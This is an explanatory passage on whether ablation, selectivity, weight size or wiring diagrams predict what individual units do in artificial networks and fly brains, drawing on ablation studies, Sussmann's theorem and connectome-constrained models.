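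This scale also shows how zero ablation can go wrong. If a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version, then λ = 0 corresponds to an activation of 5. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which corresponds to λ = −5. That would push the neuron far past its value for the false statement instead of just removing the difference between true and false.

Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of these relationships from the weights. The more closely a core neuron's output weights matched a later unit's input weights, the steeper the later unit's slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match did not predict whether the slope was positive or negative. The study covered only one main task and selected units whose output weights clearly promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so counterweights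 may be less common on other tasks or among other units.

### Do selective units matter more?

Removing every unit in a large network takes a lot of computation, so a property that predicted the damage would be useful. One candidate is selectivity. Morcos and colleagues defined a unit's class selectivity as

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class of image and m₂ is its average on all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

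Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much damage removing it would cause. The correlation between the two was only 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. They concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

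Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

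The two studies are compatible. Like Morcos and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues found that selective units mattered less for overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to harm the worst-affected class. Choosing the worst of 365 classes after each ablation exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some classes will look worse by chance, but this would not explain why removing a bed detector affects hostels and bedrooms in particular.

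*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that even a perfect set of ablations couldn't show whether a network needs selective units, because ablation tests only the solution that training happened to find. It adds that redundancy can distort the results of removing single units. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training. They found that networks did not need to learn it, and that learning it sometimes impaired them, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters in the first stages of training.

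### Do large weights matter more?

The size of a unit's weights was a better predictor in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Removing units with a larger sum of absolute weights tended to reduce accuracy more, both overall and on the worst-affected class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance.

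Chen, Yin and colleagues (July 2026) show in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* that this relationship is much weaker for individual weights. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their results are about connections instead of whole units. They ranked the weights of three image classifiers by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They tested on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

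First, they set weights to zero one at a time and ranked them by the change in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, just over 25% of the most important tenth of weights were also among the largest tenth. Chance would give 10%, so size is informative, but selecting the largest weights misses most of the important ones. In the larger networks, removing one weight changes accuracy so little that the ranking is partly noise.

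Next, they changed groups of weights without removing them. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest tenth of weights lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights instead lowered accuracy by 74 and 5 points, respectively. Addition is the fairer comparison because multiplication changes large weights by larger amounts.

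Finally, they removed one group at a time and retrained the rest of the network for 20 rounds. The networks could recover from losing any tenth of their weights except the largest tenth. In the ResNets, the permanent damage came mainly from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. They recovered almost fully from losing other parts of the top tenth.

Large weights therefore matter a lot as a group, although the size of one weight is a poor guide to its importance. The exact figures are less certain, because Chen and colleagues report no measures of variation between runs and give conflicting accounts of the performance loss that remained after retraining. They put it at 10% to 20% in their summary, but in their detailed results they report that the ResNets fell to the level of guessing on CIFAR-10.

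A unit's incoming weights alone can't reliably measure its importance, because the damage from removing it also depends on its outgoing weights. In Wang's experiments, the units that failed to specialise before others did had large incoming weights, but removing them would have changed nothing.

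## Can a wiring diagram alone predict what each unit does?

A diagram showing only which units connect would have looked the same for the one unit that learned Wang's whole task as for the seven that ended up with no effect. Their weights told them apart. Whether a wiring diagram can predict a unit's role therefore depends on how much the diagram includes. A researcher might know:

- which units connect
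- the sign and strength of each connection
- each unit's response function, meaning how it turns its total input into an output, including its bias and, in some networks, how quickly it reacts
- the inputs that the network meets

In an artificial network, researchers can look up every connection, weight and response function exactly. In a piece of brain, neuroscientists can now use electron microscopes to map every connection, producing a map called a connectome. The number of synapses (points of contact) between two cells gives some indication of how strong their connection is, but nobody can yet measure how every cell in the same circuit responds to its input.

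### One diagram, three functions

Suppose two ReLU units, A and B, have no biases and feed each other through equal weights. A also receives a steady outside input of 1.2, and B receives one of 0.8. The table shows where the two activations settle for three different weights.

| Weight in each direction | A | B | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.13 | 1.87 | strengthens both inputs and narrows the gap between them |
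| −0.5 | 1.07 | 0.27 | widens the gap |
| −2 | 1.2 or 0 | 0 or 0.8 | remembers which unit was on before |

With a weight of −2, the pair has two stable states. If A is on, it subtracts 2.4 from B's input of 0.8 and keeps B off. If B is on, it subtracts 1.6 from A's input of 1.2 and keeps A off. The pair stays in its current state until a strong enough outside signal changes it.

A diagram showing only that A and B feed each other fits all three cases. Adding the connections' signs would rule out the first case but wouldn't distinguish a pair that compares its inputs from one that stores a memory. The response function matters too. If both units had a bias of −2, neither would activate for these inputs at any of the three weights.

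Even a complete description of the weights and response functions is not enough to determine the pair's role. If the weights stay at −2 but B loses its outside input, B never turns on and A's activation equals its own outside input. The two units worked together as a memory before, but now A relays a signal and B does nothing.

### Swapping hidden units

A hidden unit's position in its layer is unrelated to its role. Swapping two hidden units, along with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. In a convolutional network, this applies to whole channels. The 27 hidden units of the shape-from-shading network could be arranged in about 10²⁸ orders without changing its output. Similarly, the number 776 identifies the plural unit in one trained LSTM but has no meaning in another.

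To compare units across networks, researchers need a description that does not depend on the order of the units. The review *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) represents each unit as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights. A hidden unit in the shape-from-shading network would have 122 + 24 = 146 coordinates. Swapping two units leaves the set of points unchanged. If the points form clusters, the units in a cluster have similar wiring and may share a role.

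### Sussmann's theorem

Two networks might compute the same function with hidden units that do entirely different things. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that this is impossible for one kind of network, provided that none of its hidden units is redundant. The networks in question have a single hidden layer of tanh units:

y = c + v₁ · tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ · tanh(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Here w, b and v are a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and c is the output's bias. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, restate the conditions:

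- no hidden unit has incoming weights that are all zero
- no hidden unit has outgoing weights that are all zero
- no two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones

If two networks meet these conditions and give the same output for every input, they have the same number of hidden units, and one can be turned into the other by reordering hidden units and flipping their signs. A sign flip negates a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. This leaves the output unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 3 · tanh(2x + 1) is the same function as −3 · tanh(−2x − 1). With three hidden units, there are 6 orders and 8 combinations of signs, so exactly 48 settings of the weights and biases give the same function.

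The conditions exclude units whose roles the function cannot determine. If two units both compute tanh(2x + 1), the function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Weights of 1 and 2 give the same function as 0 and 3, or −5 and 8, so the function does not determine how much each unit contributes. A unit with no outgoing weights could detect anything without changing the function. A unit with no incoming weights gives a constant output, which the output's bias could supply instead.

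Sussmann also showed that a network breaks one of these conditions exactly when a smaller network could compute the same function. Such networks are vanishingly rare when weights are set at random. But Farrugia-Roberts (*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, 2023) points out that training does not choose weights at random and may favour these simpler solutions. Farrugia-Roberts also proved that any such network is connected to every other network of the same size and function by a continuous path of weight changes that leaves the output unchanged throughout.

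Mathematicians have extended the uniqueness result to other networks. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) proves that, with some technical exceptions, the output of a tanh network with any number of layers determines its architecture, weights and biases. *For neural networks, function determines form* (1993) gives a similar result for continuous-time recurrent networks. Results for ReLU networks account for the fact that rescaling a unit's weights, rather than flipping their signs, can leave the output unchanged.

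The theorem infers a network's weights from the exact function it computes, which is the reverse of predicting what each unit does from the wiring. Two networks that recognise digits equally well usually disagree on some images, so the theorem does not imply that their hidden units match. Even nearly identical outputs can come from very different weights. But Bioli and colleagues showed that if the outputs of networks converge on those of a network with the same number of hidden units, none of them redundant, their weights must converge on its weights too, apart from swaps and sign flips. The result does not include a bound on how close the outputs must be for the weights to be similar.

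### Compass and shifter units

A comparison between an artificial network and a fly's brain suggests that training can also produce similar wiring in networks that do not compute exactly the same function. Flies and rodents have cells that track which way the animal is facing. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks of 100 units to do the same. Each network received a simulated animal's starting direction and then its turning speed every 25 milliseconds, and had to output the animal's current direction. Any unit could connect to any other but not to itself, and the initial weights were random.

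After training, 12 units were inactive and the rest fell into two main classes. Compass units each responded to a particular direction, regardless of turning speed. Shifter units also each responded to a particular direction, but some were more active during clockwise turns and others during counterclockwise turns.

The classes had distinct wiring. Compass units excited other compass units with similar preferred directions and inhibited those with opposite ones. This keeps a single "bump" of activity in place, centred on the units for the current direction. Clockwise shifters excited compass units whose preferred directions lay slightly clockwise of their own, and inhibited those on the other side. When an animal facing north starts turning east, the clockwise shifters for north become more active. They excite the compass units for directions just east of north and inhibit those for directions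 just west of it, so the bump moves east. Counterclockwise shifters had the mirror-image wiring.

Cutting connections confirmed these roles. The bump dissolved when Cueva and colleagues cut the compass units' outgoing connections and formed again when they restored them. When the animal was still, cutting the clockwise shifters' outgoing connections made the bump drift counterclockwise, so the two groups of shifters must normally push against each other even at rest. With both groups cut off, the compass units could still hold a direction.

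Much of this resembles the fly. Its compass cells also seem to excite their neighbours and inhibit distant cells, although researchers inferred that from the effects of stimulating cells, not from the anatomy. Its shifter cells, on the two sides of a structure called the protocerebral bridge, connect to compass cells with an offset in the direction of the turn. But each connects to a single compass cell, whereas the network's shifters connected to many. Cueva and colleagues predicted that the fly's shifters also inhibit compass cells on the lagging side, which nobody had observed.

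Cueva and colleagues sorted the units by activity before examining their weights. They found that units with different roles had different wiring, but their results don't show that the roles could have been identified from the weights alone. The number of units in each role also depended on the inputs. Networks trained on slow turns developed more compass units, and those trained on fast turns developed more shifters.

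### A model built on the fly's connectome

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tested more directly how much a connectome can predict. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using its measured wiring but no recordings of its activity.

The model has 45,669 cells of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Two cells connect in the model only if the connectome has synapses between them. The number of synapses sets the relative strength of connections between the same two types, so ten synapses are twice as strong as five. Chemical markers in the cells determine whether each connection is positive or negative. The connectome does not include the strength of a single synapse for each pair of types, how quickly each type responds, or its resting voltage, which acts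 much like a bias. Because all cells of a type share these values, the model has only 734 unknown numbers. Without the connectome, it would have well over a million.

To find the unknown values, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate motion in video clips. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting values and compared the ten best models with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual cells respond more strongly to brightening and others to dimming. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the ten models' median prediction was correct for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion and that the cells that provide their input do not.

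Inspecting each cell's immediate inputs would not have been enough to predict which cells detect the direction of motion. To do so, a cell needs asymmetrically arranged inputs from several points in the visual field. Lappalainen and colleagues estimated that 19 cell types have such inputs, but the models predicted that only 12 of them are selective for direction.

They then withheld some of the information to see which predictions depended on it.

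| Prediction | Information it needed |
|---|---|
| Whether a cell prefers brightening or dimming | the signs of the connections |
| Whether T4 and T5 cells are selective for direction | which individual cells connect, and training on the motion task |
| Which direction they prefer | the numbers of synapses as well |

The models still predicted the preference for brightening or dimming well when they had the full connectome but random values for the unknown parameters, so this preference seems to follow largely from the wiring and the signs of the connections. These are not enough to predict direction selectivity, which also depends on timing and the balance between inputs. The models had to learn both from the task.

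### The same wiring, opposite roles

Even the connectome and the task together did not always determine a cell's role. The 50 trained models all had the same connections, signs and synapse counts, but their T4c cells, a subtype of T4 that detects upward motion in real flies, responded differently. T4c preferred upward motion in some models and downward motion in others, and in a third group it had no preferred direction.

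The difference between the upward and downward models came from two of T4c's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit it from either side. In flies, Mi4 responds more strongly to brightening and Mi9 to dimming. The upward models learned this arrangement, but the downward models learned the opposite one, which reversed T4c's preferred direction. Both solutions worked almost equally well, with an average error on the motion task of 5.297 for the upward models and 5.316 for the downward ones, compared with 5.357 for models without a preferred direction.

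One measurement can resolve such a disagreement. If researchers know that T4c prefers upward motion and discard the models that predict otherwise, the remaining models also correctly predict the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

Sparse wiring also makes units' responses easier to predict. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one by training a new network with the same connections but without knowing their strengths. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the units' responses in the new network had a median correlation of 0.85 with those in the original. When 80% existed, the correlation was only 0.38. A sparse diagram leaves fewer strengths to guess, so fewer solutions are possible. When the researchers also had a rough measurement of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the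 network was.

The fly model's success does not prove that the exact wiring is responsible. In the comparisons above, Lappalainen and colleagues withheld parts of the connectome rather than replacing it with a scrambled one. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) argues that real wiring should be compared with random wiring in an otherwise identical model, and that the random wiring should usually preserve more than the total number of connections, for example the number each cell has. *FlyHack* (2026), a stress test of the fly model, concludes that the behaviours it tested do not isolate an effect of wiring. The circuits it found also varied between the trained models. In the fly larva, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) attributes the overall size of the response to the number and strength of cells' connections, and the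 routing of inputs to the exact wiring.

Some predictions are based on wiring, without any training. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked out the receptive fields of six other cell types in the fly's visual system from their connections. Seung predicted that these cells encode the local orientation of what the fly sees, as part of a circuit for recognising shapes. Recordings from the cells could test this prediction.

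### What a few recordings add

The T4c example suggests combining a connectome with recordings from some of the cells. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how far this can go. They used pairs of recurrent networks. One, the "teacher", stood for a brain. The other, the "student", had exactly the same connections, but its units' biases and gains were unknown. (A unit's gain sets how steeply its output rises with its input.)

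In a 2024 talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that a connectome often does not determine how a network carries out a given task. A student trained on the teacher's task could learn it with activity unlike the teacher's, as the downward-preferring fly models had done.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar then trained the student to match the recorded activity of a few of the teacher's units. The student's other units now predicted the activity of the teacher's unrecorded units far better than chance. The predictions failed when the student did not have the teacher's connections, probably because knowing the weights leaves far fewer parameters to infer from the recordings. A network of 100 units without self-connections has 9,900 possible weights, but only 100 biases and 100 gains.

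The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly how many independent patterns the units' activity combines, and not on the size of the network. In a network built on the connectome of the adult fly's head-direction system, two patterns accounted for 91% of the variation across 100 units while the network held a direction in memory. The theory also identifies which units would be most informative to record. Besides artificial teachers, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied it to this network and to one built on the connectome of the fly larva's movement circuit. In both cases the teacher was still a simulation, so the student only had to recover biases and gains. For a real fly, the response functions assumed in the student might also have the wrong form.

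### When influence ignores the wiring

Even when the weights are known, a unit's effects are also hard to read from its direct connections. *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022) studied this in an echo state network, the type that Fakhar and colleagues used. It measured each unit's influence on every other unit with Shapley values, then compared these influences with the connections.

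In a well-tuned network, one unit's influence on another depended little on whether, or how strongly, the two were directly connected. In a badly tuned network with the same connections, the wiring determined how units influenced one another. The study attributes this difference to indirect influence, which passes through other units and may contribute to the well-tuned network's better performance. According to a talk on this work, *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, every unit could influence others even though the network was sparse.

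The same diagram could behave either way, depending on the size of its weights. As an invented example, suppose a network has 100 units, each with ten outgoing connections. On average, one two-step path, ten three-step paths and 100 four-step paths lead from any unit to any other. If every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, a direct connection passes on 5% of a change and a two-step path only 0.25%, so direct connections dominate. If the weights are 0.3 or −0.3, a direct connection passes on 30%, a two-step path 9%, a three-step path 2.7% and a four-step path 0.8%. Longer paths are weaker, but there are so many that their combined effect can rival that of a direct connection, even though paths with opposite signs partly cancel. Béna and Goodman's modules mixed their information through indirect routes of this kind.

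Despite this result, the wiring still matters in a well-tuned network. All the indirect influence travels along connections, and anyone with the complete weights and response functions could calculate it by running the network, as the researchers did. But one cannot infer whether one unit affects another just by checking whether they are connected. Training also never changes the internal weights of an echo state network, so it does not adapt them to the units' roles as it did in the head-direction network.

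Indirect paths do not always carry much influence, either. Short paths link almost any two cells in the adult fly's brain, but *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* found that small, nearly independent groups of cells best described the activity in a linear model based on the connectome. Stimulating one group in the model had little effect on cells outside it. Testing whether this is true of a living fly would require experiments that stimulate the cells.
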